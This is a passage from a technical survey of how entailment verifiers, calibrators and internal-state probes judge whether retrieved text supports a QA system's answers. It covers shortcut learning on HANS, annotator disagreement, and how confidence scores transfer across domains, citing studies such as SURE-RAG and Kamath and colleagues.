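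BERT did almost exactly that after training on MNLI. The table shows its results alongside those that *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports for four later models. The last three columns give the percentage correct on entailed pairs, then on the others, rounded to whole numbers. Guessing would give 50% on each kind of pair.

| Model | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
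|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 16 | 99 / 4 | 98 / 16 |
| GPT-4 | 86 | 97 / 100 | 96 / 74 | 97 / 80 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76 | 81 / 98 | 89 / 49 | 78 / 47 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 57 | 70 / 84 | 59 / 58 | 68 / 40 |
| LLaMA2-Chat-13B | 54 | 99 / 42 | 100 / 6 | 96 / 1 |

Some HANS sentences are hard for people too. Crowd workers judged 76% of a sample correctly, and three linguists judged 97% correctly. But the crowd workers did about equally well on both kinds of pair, so they were not following the faulty rules.

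McCoy and colleagues mostly blame the training data. MNLI has 2,158 training pairs that fit the lexical overlap rule and only 261 that break it, so a model loses little by adopting the rule. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100%. The improvement did not always extend to new sentence types. In one test, they left out passive sentences that entail their hypothesis but kept those that do not. BERT then misjudged every passive sentence that did entail its hypothesis, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means no entailment.

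GPT-4 had largely overcome the lexical overlap rule by 2024, but it still wrongly accepted about a quarter of the non-entailed subsequence pairs. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy on non-entailed constituent pairs to 94.0% but lowered it on non-entailed subsequence pairs to 61.3%. Giving a model examples could also lower accuracy. LLaMA2-Chat-70B fell from 40.7% on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs without examples to 3.6% after seeing three solved pairs from MNLI.

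Small models still do badly. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scored 52% on HANS overall and about 10% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs. A method for removing shortcuts raised these scores to 64% and 54%, though the second score varied widely between training runs. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), baseline models with ordinary fine-tuning on text alone labelled 94.7% of HANS pairs as entailed. Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, scored 52.3% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

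A designer who chooses a small verifier to save money should therefore test it on pairs like these. Search tends to find passages that share words with the question, so word overlap is common in QA. The statement about Daryl may be an example, since nearly all its content words have a match in the premise. But Chen and colleagues' verifier made many more real mistakes by rejecting supported answers than by accepting unsupported ones. Its main weakness on those datasets may have been failing to recognise support, although the counts also depend on how many of the QA model's answers were right.

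### Whether current language models need the clues

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models, most of them current, by deleting words from NLI pairs. If a model can still find the label after all the nouns have gone, it is probably relying on something other than the meaning of the two sentences. They measured the share of above-chance performance that a model retains:

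R = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (original accuracy − chance).

If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% on a task with three labels, where chance is 33.3%, R is about 47.

A model might also do well on MNLI because it has seen the dataset in training. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis collected new pairs whose premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, some in MNLI's style and some with instructions to avoid the best-known clues. Volunteers then checked the labels.

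With nouns removed from the text, the eight models retained 50–75% of their above-chance performance on the MNLI-style pairs and 37–57% on the pairs without clues. Every model retained more on the MNLI-style pairs, so they all seem able to use the clues. But the clues don't seem necessary, since the models labelled 93–98% of the pairs without clues correctly when given the full text. This is good evidence that current models can judge entailment between short texts, even though the new pairs were fairly easy and most had been checked by only one volunteer.

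Prior knowledge is harder to rule out as the source of a model's correct judgments. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also used 1,519 yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, whose wording reveals little about the answers. When they removed the evidence passages, six models retained 64–89% of their above-chance ability to rank "yes" cases above "no" cases, probably because they had already learned much of the biomedicine.

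An entailment judge with the same knowledge might accept a statement because it is true, even if the passage doesn't support it. The BioASQ result makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because the models were given no passage. A judge that relies on memory when it has no passage may still reject an inadequate one. A direct test would pair true statements with passages that don't support them and count how many the judge accepts.

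### From entailment models to language model judges

Chen and colleagues note that by 2019 several groups had used NLI models to detect factual errors in machine-written summaries. *TRUE* (Honovich and colleagues, 2022) collected 11 datasets in which people had judged whether a text was consistent with its source, and found that large NLI models were among the best automatic judges. TRUE-NLI, the model that missed 17 of 62 sufficient contexts in Joren and colleagues' test, follows the same design.

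In *MiniCheck* (2024), Tang, Laban and Durrett trained a model with 770 million parameters to judge whether a document supports a statement. They used GPT-4 to write training examples with realistic factual errors, and combined existing datasets into a benchmark for this task called LLM-AggreFact. The model matched GPT-4's accuracy on the benchmark at about 1/400 of the cost.

Training data written by a language model can have the same weakness as data written by crowd workers. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained on SNLI hypotheses without their premises correctly labelled 72% of SNLI's test pairs and 88% of pairs written by GPT-4. GPT-4's hypotheses apparently contained the same clues in a stronger form. This does not show that MiniCheck's examples have the problem, since GPT-4 wrote them by a different procedure.

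Developers can also skip the special training and prompt a general language model to judge entailment. Hsia, Lipton and Singh (2026), in *Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA*, did this for questions with several possible answers. They gave a model the retrieved web pages and the hypothesis that a particular answer was the answer to the question, and calculated

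score = P(entailment) − P(contradiction).

This takes a lot of computation when the pages are long, because the model has to reread them for each answer. On 25 questions with an average of 2.24 possible answers, it processed about 94,000 tokens (words or word fragments) per question in about 9 seconds. A reasoning version of the model that considered all the answers together needed less than half as much input, but it wrote about 1,400 tokens and took 24 seconds. A RoBERTa verifier that reads one sentence needs far less computation than either, but it misses evidence elsewhere in the passage.

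A more capable judge still needs checking. Hsia and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to remove questions for which a supposedly wrong answer was also correct, and one of them reviewed 75 of its decisions. Of the 22 answers that GPT-5.5 had marked as also correct, the reviewer agreed about 8, disagreed about 9 and was unsure about 5. Among the 53 that it had not marked as correct, the reviewer found only one clear mistake. GPT-5.5 saw no passages, so the audit tested how well it judges whether an answer fits a question, not whether a text supports the answer.

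### Disagreement about the labels

The measured accuracy of any judge depends on the labels, and people often disagree about entailment. ChaosNLI contains 100 new labels for each of about 1,500 SNLI pairs and 1,500 MNLI pairs. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) reports that the most common new label differed from the original label for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs.

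In one MNLI pair, the premise is "I thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's." The hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like working on Liddy's campaign the best. The original label is neutral, presumably because there may have been other campaigns, but 66 of the 100 annotators chose entailment. Llama 3.1 405B also chose entailment, which counts as an error under the original label even though it matches the majority.

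The ChaosNLI pairs are harder than average, so the rates of 25% and 32% do not apply to the full datasets. On the MNLI pairs, though, switching to the majority label raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B from 57.7% to 67.5% with no change to the model. Madaan and colleagues also read 40 of the 405B model's apparent mistakes on MNLI and found some ambiguity in every one.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only the new pairs on which the volunteers' labels matched the intended one. This makes the 93–98% a more reliable measure for clear cases, but it is of little use to a designer for contested ones, such as whether a global release date covers the United States. For those, a system could show the user a probability instead of a yes or no, ideally one that matches the share of people who would accept the inference. Madaan and colleagues found that larger models came closer to this, but the models'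 probabilities still differed from people's votes much more than one group of people differed from another.

### Supported answers to the wrong question

A text can also support a statement that does not answer the question. More than a third of the supported answers in the retail study were incorrect, some perhaps for this reason. Including the whole question in the hypothesis should expose such answers, but Hsia and colleagues' experiments suggest that this works only some of the time.

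Their main example is a question about the original Broadway production of the musical *Wicked*. The correct answer is Kristin Chenoweth, but more of the retrieved web pages mention Ariana Grande, who appeared in the film. The pages are accurate and support Grande as the answer to a very similar question, but the word "Broadway" in this one is all that rules her out.

Hsia and colleagues tested this kind of choice on AmbigQA, a dataset of questions with several interpretations, and on questions from SituatedQA whose answers depend on the date. The model had to choose from a short list that always included the correct answer and at least one near miss. In another version of the AmbigQA test, a language model extracted the list from the retrieved pages.

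Their own method, Joint Constraint Aggregation (JCA), has three steps:

1. *List the requirements.* The model breaks the question into separate conditions, such as the role, the production and the type of answer.
2. *Check each answer.* For every condition, the model decides whether the retrieved pages show that the answer satisfies it, show that the answer violates it, or leave the matter open. It gives a short reason each time.
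3. *Compare the answers.* The model reads these reports together and chooses the answer that best meets the conditions.

The table shows Qwen3-30B's accuracy on the hard questions, those where more pages mentioned a near miss than the correct answer. The last two rows are for a version of the model that reasons before it answers.

| Method | AmbigQA | AmbigQA, extracted answers | SituatedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
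| Choose directly | 82.3% | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Write out reasoning, then choose | 86.4% | 86.9% | 60.5% |
| Choose the highest entailment score | 85.7% | 88.9% | 59.7% |
| JCA | 93.5% | 95.5% | 81.1% |
| Reasoning version, without JCA | 94.6% | 90.4% | 87.4% |
| Reasoning version, with JCA | 95.6% | 91.4% | 90.3% |

The entailment score ranked a wrong answer first for about 40% of the hard SituatedQA questions, even though the hypothesis contained the full question. JCA did much better. With the reasoning version, however, its advantage nearly disappeared, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A model that reasons well may check the conditions without a separate procedure.

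The number of pages supporting a near miss can affect a model's choice, even when evidence for the correct answer is available. Hsia and colleagues varied the mix of pages while keeping the question and the list of answers the same. On AmbigQA, they changed the ratio of pages supporting the correct answer to pages supporting the near miss from 4:1 to 1:4. The share of questions on which the model chose the near miss rose from 9.9% to 26.7% when it wrote out its reasoning, and from 8.1% to 16.0% when it used JCA.

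Simple verdicts can also lose the detail that separates two answers. One question asks which actress said "never mind" on *Saturday Night Live*. The candidates are Gilda Radner and Emily Litella, the character she played. In step 2, the model decided that both satisfied every condition, so adding up the verdicts produced a tie. The written reasons still identified Radner as the actress and Litella as the character, and in step 3 the model chose Radner.

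JCA improves accuracy, but some of the gain may not come from better use of the evidence. In the last step, the model receives the reports but not the pages, and it can draw on what it learned in training. It might choose Radner on that basis rather than from the reports, which would again make the answer right for the wrong reason. JCA also always chooses one of the answers it receives. When Hsia and colleagues extracted possible answers from web pages, the correct one was missing for 31.4% of the questions that had at least one extracted answer. JCA would have picked a wrong answer to each of these questions, while a verifier with a threshold could have rejected all the extracted answers.

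## Does confidence improved by a verifier carry over to new domains?

A verifier that sometimes misjudges whether a text supports an answer can still help a system choose which answers to give, as long as right answers usually score higher than wrong ones. Developers tune these scores on the data they have, but users ask about other subjects or supply other kinds of text, a difference known as domain shift. A score that works well on encyclopedia articles may be misleading on web pages or medical abstracts.

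### Why a QA model is overconfident on unfamiliar text

A QA model such as BERT gives each possible answer in the passage a raw score z, and a formula called softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^zₙ).

If three candidate answers score 5, 3 and 1, the first gets a probability of about 87%. If nothing in the passage fits the question well and the scores are −5, −7 and −9, the first still gets about 87%, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores. Training can bring these probabilities close to the model's real accuracy on familiar data, but it does not adjust them for other data.

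Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, trained BERT on SQuAD and tested it on SQuAD and five other datasets. It answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only between 18% and 48% of those in the other datasets. Answers to which it gave a probability of about 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the other datasets, so the model was underconfident on SQuAD and overconfident elsewhere. It was underconfident because SQuAD lists one answer per question in training but accepts several in testing.

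This matters most when a system receives both familiar and unfamiliar questions. A confidence threshold of 0.6 accepts answers to unfamiliar questions that are much less reliable than those to familiar ones. When the test questions were all familiar or all unfamiliar, the highest softmax probability ranked answers about as well as Kamath and colleagues' more elaborate method.

### A calibrator trained on a third domain

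That method adds a calibrator, a small classifier that predicts whether the QA model's answer is right. It uses seven features: the length of the passage, the length of the answer, and the five highest softmax probabilities. It doesn't take the text of the question or passage as input, so it can't check whether the passage supports the answer.

Kamath and colleagues assumed that developers can't foresee what users will ask, but can collect some questions from another domain. They trained the calibrator on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a second dataset, such as NewsQA, which uses news articles. They tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from a third dataset, such as TriviaQA. The table gives averages over all 20 ways of choosing the second and third datasets. Each figure is the highest coverage the system reached at the stated accuracy.

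| Measure of confidence | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| The same, with the extra questions used to train the QA model | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The last row is calculated from the QA model's accuracy on the mixed questions, 59.9%. A perfect ranking would put all the right answers first, and the system could then add wrong ones until its accuracy fell to 80%, at a coverage of 59.9% / 0.8 = 74.9%. The best calibrator closed about 29% of the gap between the softmax probability's coverage and this limit.

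Most of the gain came from using a calibrator, even one trained only on SQuAD, which raised coverage by 5.4 points. Adding questions from the other dataset raised it by another 2.4. Those questions were still more useful for training the calibrator than for training the QA model, which improved little on the remaining datasets when trained on them.

Passage length was surprisingly important, and coverage fell to 51.7% without it. Long passages contain more possible answers, but length also differs greatly between datasets, so it helps indicate which kind of question the calibrator is scoring. A system whose passages all have similar lengths would probably gain less from using it. Kamath and colleagues also ran the QA model 30 times with random parts switched off and averaged the probabilities. Using these averages raised the calibrator's coverage to 60.0% but took about 30 times as much computation.

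### Adding an entailment score

The verifier that Chen and colleagues built does read the text, so it could correct mistakes that lengths and probabilities do not reveal. They tested it on five datasets: Natural Questions, which they had also used for training, TriviaQA, BioASQ, SQuAD 2.0, and the version of SQuAD with Jia and Liang's misleading sentences. They combined the QA model's probability with the verifier's probability of entailment by logistic regression, the method that Joren and colleagues later used with sufficiency labels:

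y = logistic(w₁p_QA + w₂p_NLI).

Chen and colleagues fitted the two weights on 100 held-out examples from Natural Questions. The sample is small, but there is little to fit. The logistic function does not change the order of the answers, so if both weights are positive, the ranking depends only on the ratio of the weights. If both weights are 1, an answer with a QA probability of 0.9 and an entailment probability of 0.1 has a total of 1.0 and ranks below one with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, whose total is 1.4.

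When the system answered only the 20% of questions with the highest scores, this combination raised the average F1 from 81.6 to 87.1, closing about 30% of the gap to a perfect score. The verifier used here was trained on both NQ-NLI and MNLI. A verifier trained on NQ-NLI alone also helped, but less.

Chen and colleagues tested two entailment models trained only on general data, without using the QA model's probability. One was trained on MNLI and the other on FEVER, a collection of claims that people checked against Wikipedia. Both ranked answers badly on average. The verifiers trained on pairs from Natural Questions did about as well alone as the QA model, so the improvement required both the verifier's score and the QA model's probability.

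Combining any two models can improve a ranking, because their random errors partly cancel out. To check for this effect, Chen and colleagues trained a second, identical QA model and combined it with the first using the same formula. They report that combining the QA model with the NLI verifier gave the best results overall, and conclude that the verifier adds information the QA model lacks. But they show the comparison only as curves on a graph, so readers can't easily tell how much of the gain a second QA model would have provided.

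### What the average over five datasets hides

Chen and colleagues trained the QA model and verifier on one of the five datasets, so the average is not purely a measure of transfer. They state that the combined score did much better than the QA model on all five, but the average does not show how evenly the gain was spread. A rise from 81.6 to 87.1 could mean 5.5 points on every dataset, or 12 on two of them and little more than 1 on each of the others.

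The MNLI model failed overall, but it ranked answers better than the QA model on both versions of SQuAD, where a small mismatch between question and passage often makes an answer wrong. The QA model had its largest advantage on Natural Questions, the dataset it was trained on. A designer who looked only at the average might discard a verifier that would be useful for questions like those in SQuAD.

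How the results are averaged also matters. Chen and colleagues ranked the answers within each dataset before averaging across datasets. The top 20% may therefore correspond to very different score cutoffs, such as 0.9 in one dataset and 0.6 in another. A system that can't tell which domain a question comes from has to use one cutoff for all of them. Kamath and colleagues included this difficulty in their test by mixing two datasets.

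Chen and colleagues found the seven-feature calibrator no better than the QA model's own probability, but they trained it only on Natural Questions and never mixed datasets in testing. Kamath and colleagues had also found almost no benefit from the calibrator in unmixed tests, so the two studies may not conflict. The entailment score helped even without mixed datasets, so it does more than detect an unfamiliar domain. This test does not show whether it would also help when one threshold is used across several domains.

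### When support depends on several passages

The 2021 verifier reads one sentence, but a RAG system may retrieve several passages that support the answer only in combination. *SURE-RAG*, a paper from May 2026, addresses this problem. A simple approach is to score each passage separately and take the maximum or the mean, but both can fail.

The HotpotQA question about the nature reserve illustrates why. Its answer depends on two passages, one about the reserve's bonobos and one about their former name. Suppose a verifier gives these two passages support scores of 0.9 each and three irrelevant passages 0.05 each. The maximum is 0.9 and the mean is 0.39. If another irrelevant passage replaces the one about the reserve, the maximum is still 0.9, although no passage now connects the question with bonobos. The mean falls to 0.22, but it would fall to the same value if both necessary passages stayed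 and the search returned five more irrelevant ones. The mean can also dilute the effect of a single passage that clearly contradicts the answer.

The SURE-RAG verifier works in three steps:

1. *Score each passage.* DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, estimates the probabilities that a passage supports the answer, refutes it or does neither.
2. *Describe the whole set.* A program calculates features from these probabilities, such as the strongest support, the strongest refutation and the amount of disagreement. It can add a measure of how uncertain the search step was.
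3. *Decide.* A logistic regression turns the features into probabilities for three labels: supported, refuted and insufficient. The system subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the probability of "supported", and answers only if "supported" is the likeliest label and the result passes a threshold.

The researchers tested it on 4,026 examples they made from HotpotQA. Some pair the correct answer with all the necessary facts. Others pair it with passages that have a necessary fact removed, are related but inadequate, or are irrelevant. In the rest, the researchers changed the answer so that the original passages contradict it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels.

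| Method | Macro-F1 | F1 for "supported" |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap only | 0.610 | 0.639 |
| Maximum over passages | 0.595 | 0.320 |
| Mean over passages | 0.652 | 0.544 |
| DeBERTa reading all passages together | 0.889 | 0.850 |
| SURE-RAG | 0.895 | 0.847 |

On a matched set of 438 examples, SURE-RAG scored 0.895 and GPT-4o scored 0.728. SURE-RAG had an advantage because it was trained on examples of this kind, while GPT-4o had only instructions. Having DeBERTa read all the passages together worked almost as well as SURE-RAG, but that method gives less indication of why it rejected an answer.

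SURE-RAG's score also depends on the retrieval feature, whose values came from how the researchers built the dataset. Macro-F1 fell to 0.837 without this feature, and to 0.835 when scores from BM25, a standard search method, replaced it. Both results are far above those for the maximum and the mean, but below that of the model that reads everything together. Removing the measures of disagreement, conflict or coverage of the answer's claims made almost no difference. Most of the realistic gain therefore seems to come from learning how to combine the passage scores rather than from the features meant to detect missing facts.

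When the system answered only the highest-scoring 30% of examples, 16.4% of its answers lacked support, compared with 25.9% for the mean and 31.8% for the maximum. At 70% coverage, about 54% of answers lacked support with all three methods. The published figures imply that only about a third of all examples were supported, so even with a perfect verifier, more than half of the answers would have lacked support at that coverage.

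### Good results that do not transfer

The ranking reversed on HaluBench, a public dataset that labels answers only as pass or fail. GPT-4o scored 0.739 for detecting unsafe answers, compared with 0.334 for SURE-RAG. Only GPT-4o was right in 291 cases, and only SURE-RAG was right in 113.

*SURE-RAG* treats this as a sign that judging whether evidence is sufficient and detecting invented content are distinct problems. They do differ, since HaluBench has longer, naturally written answers and doesn't distinguish insufficient evidence from contradiction. But ordinary domain shift could also explain much of the result. The best simple method, which used the same passage scores, reached 0.486 on HaluBench. The step that had improved results on the researchers' own dataset therefore made them worse on HaluBench, probably because it had learned how the scores combine in HotpotQA examples.

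Shortcuts in a dataset can also make a verifier look better than it is. The researchers trained simple classifiers that could not judge support properly, including one that used only the lengths of the texts and another that used only the number of words they shared. On their HotpotQA examples, the best of these reached 68% of SURE-RAG's score. On an earlier test set made from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, word overlap alone scored 1.4 times as high as SURE-RAG, and length alone scored 1.2 times as high. They kept SciFact only as a warning. A verifier that learned to use length could do well on SciFact but fail on data where length doesn't indicate support.

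### Reading correctness from a model's internal states

A language model produces long lists of numbers at each layer as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers, usually to predict whether an answer is correct. It takes much less compute than a second language model, but its developer needs access to the numbers.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, gave 11 models questions together with right and wrong answers written by others. Their main dataset was TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions invite common misconceptions. They measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. On TruthfulQA, the probes scored between 0.80 and 0.97, where random guessing would score 0.5.

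The same probes scored 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, where the questions, passages and answers are in a different format. Below 0.5, a probe tends to rank wrong answers above right ones. New probes that Cho and colleagues fitted on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the information was present in the models, but in a different place.

A simple probe helps explain this. It treats the internal values as coordinates, finds the average position of right answers and of wrong ones, and checks which average a new answer is closer to. Cho and colleagues found that this worked about as well as a trained classifier. But the line joining the two averages for TruthfulQA was almost at right angles to the line for HaluEval, so an answer's position along one was little help in predicting its position along the other.

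How much a probe improves on asking the model depends on the dataset. For Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, a probe scored 0.94 and the model's own estimate that the answer was true scored 0.64. On three ordinary datasets, the model's estimate scored 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as the probe. A developer who tested only on misconceptions would overestimate the probe's benefit elsewhere.

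*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 kinds of internal signal on answers that the models wrote themselves. It used seven datasets of three types, with short-answer, yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. The table gives AUC for four signals from Qwen3-8B. The middle column is for probes trained on one dataset and tested on another of the same type, such as from TriviaQA to another set of short-answer questions. The last column is for probes tested on a different type.

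| Signal | New dataset, same type | Different type |
|---|---|---|
| Lookback Ratio: attention to the input compared with attention to the answer so far | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Final internal state | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Internal Variance: differences between layers, and uncertainty about the next word | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Average probability of the chosen words | 0.585 | 0.571 |

The Lookback Ratio was the best signal within a type but nearly useless across types. It supplies a number for every attention head in every layer, which gives a probe many chances to learn the format of a dataset. Internal Variance supplies only three numbers. It scored lower within a type, but its score barely dropped across types. The signals ranked differently on another model, Gemma 3 12B, so a developer can't assume that Internal Variance will always be the safest choice.

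Srey and colleagues then trained probes on all seven datasets together and tested them on individual claims in longer texts about subjects such as films, cities and inventions. Some of these probes were among the best methods on average for Qwen3-8B. For Gemma and Llama, methods that needed no training often did as well or better, and several probes were close to chance in particular domains.

### Confidence in a judge's verdict

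When a language model acts as the verifier, a system may also need an estimate of how reliable each verdict is. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) estimates this from the verifier's written reasoning. It measures how many steps agree with the verdict, how one-sided the findings are, and whether the quotations occur in the source. It adds simpler features, such as the length of the reasoning and the number of hedging words, and combines them using logistic regression.

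The step-agreement measure can give a correct verdict a low score. If a text makes three claims and the judge finds that two are true and one is invented, it should reject the text, although most of its steps were favourable. Mistaken verdicts can also score highly. In 59% of the judge's errors on FEVER, at least 80% of the steps agreed with the wrong verdict.

Qi and colleagues tested transfer between FEVER, SummEval (a dataset of news summaries) and their employer's own checks of generated text about job applicants. Weights fitted on FEVER had an AUC of 0.796 on held-out FEVER examples, 0.761 on the job texts and 0.623 on the summaries. Weights fitted on the job texts had an AUC of 0.855 on the job texts but only 0.517 on the summaries. Length and hedging words were as useful as the full set of features on the job texts, but did not transfer.

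### What each score predicts

These scores are easy to confuse because researchers call most of them confidence. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) used a probe on the internal state of Gemma 3 27B just after it answered to predict whether it would accept that answer when asked to check it. The probe had an AUC of 0.986. But Gemma accepted 68% of its wrong answers, so a score can predict the model's judgement very well without predicting correctness nearly as well. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, a similar probe predicted whether the new one was right with an AUC of only 0.614.

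*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates confidence in one answer from the model's ability to answer the question. If a model gets a question right in 60 of 100 attempts, its expected accuracy on that question is 60%, even though each answer is either right or wrong. This figure helps in deciding how many attempts to make, but a user can't tell from it whether the answer on the screen is correct.

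| Study | Basis of the score | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues | Lengths and softmax probabilities | Whether the QA model's answer is correct |
| Chen and colleagues | QA probability and entailment | Whether the answer is correct |
| *SURE-RAG* | Relations between the answer and each passage | Whether the passages support the answer |
| Cho and colleagues | Internal state after a given answer | Whether that answer is correct |
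| Srey and colleagues | Internal signals while the model answers | Whether the model's own answer is correct |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Internal state after the model's answer | Whether the model will accept it, and whether a new answer will be right |
| Yang and colleagues | Mainly the question, before any answer | How often the model would answer correctly |
| Qi and colleagues | A judge's written reasoning | Whether the judge's verdict is right |

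### What helps a score transfer

Training on several domains is the remedy with the broadest support. It improved the seven-feature calibrator and helped probes much more. Cho and colleagues trained probes on three datasets at a time and tested them on one left out of training. The table gives average AUC on two sets of exam-style questions and FEVER, with results on TruthfulQA itself in the second column for comparison.

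| Model | TruthfulQA | New dataset, trained on TruthfulQA only | New dataset, trained on three others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| GPT-2 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.503 |

A probe trained on one dataset can rely on anything that separates right from wrong answers there. Training it on several datasets pushes it towards signals they share. This helped little with GPT-2 and its larger versions. All the models in the study with fewer than a billion parameters were also the ones not trained to follow instructions, so it is unclear whether their size or the lack of this training was responsible.

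The choice of training domains matters too. Kamath and colleagues found that training the calibrator on questions from TriviaQA helped most with SearchQA and vice versa, since both use snippets from the web. No other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, probably because the others rarely have multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. A developer who expects such questions should include some when training the calibrator.

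Converting different inputs into one format may also help a verifier work in new domains. The datasets that Chen and colleagues used have passages of very different lengths. After conversion, the average premise had between 16 and 21 words, not counting common words such as "the", and the average hypothesis had 8 or 9. This makes the format of the verifier's input more consistent across datasets, but it doesn't remove differences of subject, such as the medical terms in BioASQ.

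Simple classifiers were usually safer in the study by Srey and colleagues. More complex probes improved some weak signals on familiar data but generally did worse after a change of domain. But even a very simple feature, the length of a judge's reasoning, transferred badly because judges write differently about different tasks.

The quality of the training labels also affects the result. For short answers, Srey and colleagues compared labels based on shared words with labels from a language model judge. On SciQ, a set of science questions, labels from one common word-overlap measure matched a person's on 55% of answers, while the judge's labels matched on 94%. Probes trained on the judge's labels consistently did best.

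If developers can obtain labelled questions from the new domain, they should use them. Kamath and colleagues got better results by training the QA model on such questions and using its softmax probability than by training a calibrator on them. The average risk over all levels of coverage was 16.4% with the first method and 17.9% with the second. Srey and colleagues found that 128 to 256 labels were enough for many probes to work reasonably well on the domain the labels came from.

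### Better ranking does not mean better detection of missing support

Nearly all these tests measure whether correct answers rank above incorrect ones. As the example with four answers showed, two rankings can be equally accurate even though only one lets an unsupported answer through. A better score on a new domain therefore does not prove that a verifier has become better at detecting missing evidence there.

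The usual measures can penalise a system for caution. Kamath and colleagues read 100 TriviaQA answers that their calibrator had withheld even though they matched the gold answers. In 25 of them, the passage did not contain enough evidence for the answer. In a similar sample from HotpotQA, 65 of the 100 answers were each the only plausible one in the passage, so the QA model had probably guessed. They chose both samples from the calibrator's most extreme errors, so these shares do not apply to all its decisions. Each case still counted as an error, as did many justified rejections among the 2021 verifier's 300 errors. A calibrator that learned to accept these answers would get better coverage.

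Kamath and colleagues also tested whether low confidence identifies questions that the passage can't answer. On SQuAD 2.0, they treated every question with confidence below a threshold as unanswerable, and chose the threshold that gave the best score. The calibrator was right on 54.0% of questions and the softmax probability on 53.1%, while always giving the most common response would have been right on 48.9%. So although the calibrator had raised coverage on mixed questions from 48.2% to 56.1%, it was little help in recognising when the passage lacked the answer.

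A more basic limitation is that probes for correctness help identify correct answers, but not whether a passage supports them. TruthfulQA has no passages, and only one of the seven datasets that Srey and colleagues used supplied a passage with each question. A probe that detects that "Ted Danson" is the right answer need not give it a lower score when the passage does not support it.

The score that combines QA and entailment includes a check on whether the text supports the answer, but a high QA probability can outweigh a low entailment probability. With equal weights, an answer with a QA probability of 0.95 and an entailment probability of only 0.10 ranks above one with 0.50 for both. A designer who requires answers to be supported by the text should set a separate minimum for entailment instead of relying on the sum.

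*SURE-RAG* comes closest to the needed test, because many of its examples pair a correct answer with inadequate passages. When the question and answer stayed the same, removing a necessary fact always lowered the estimated probability that the passages supported the answer, by 0.42 on average. Replacing all the evidence with irrelevant passages lowered it by 0.80, so a partial gap was harder to detect than a complete one. The researchers measured this only on examples they built from HotpotQA. HaluBench does not label insufficient evidence separately, so the poor result there does not show whether the verifier's ability to notice a missing fact transfers to other data.
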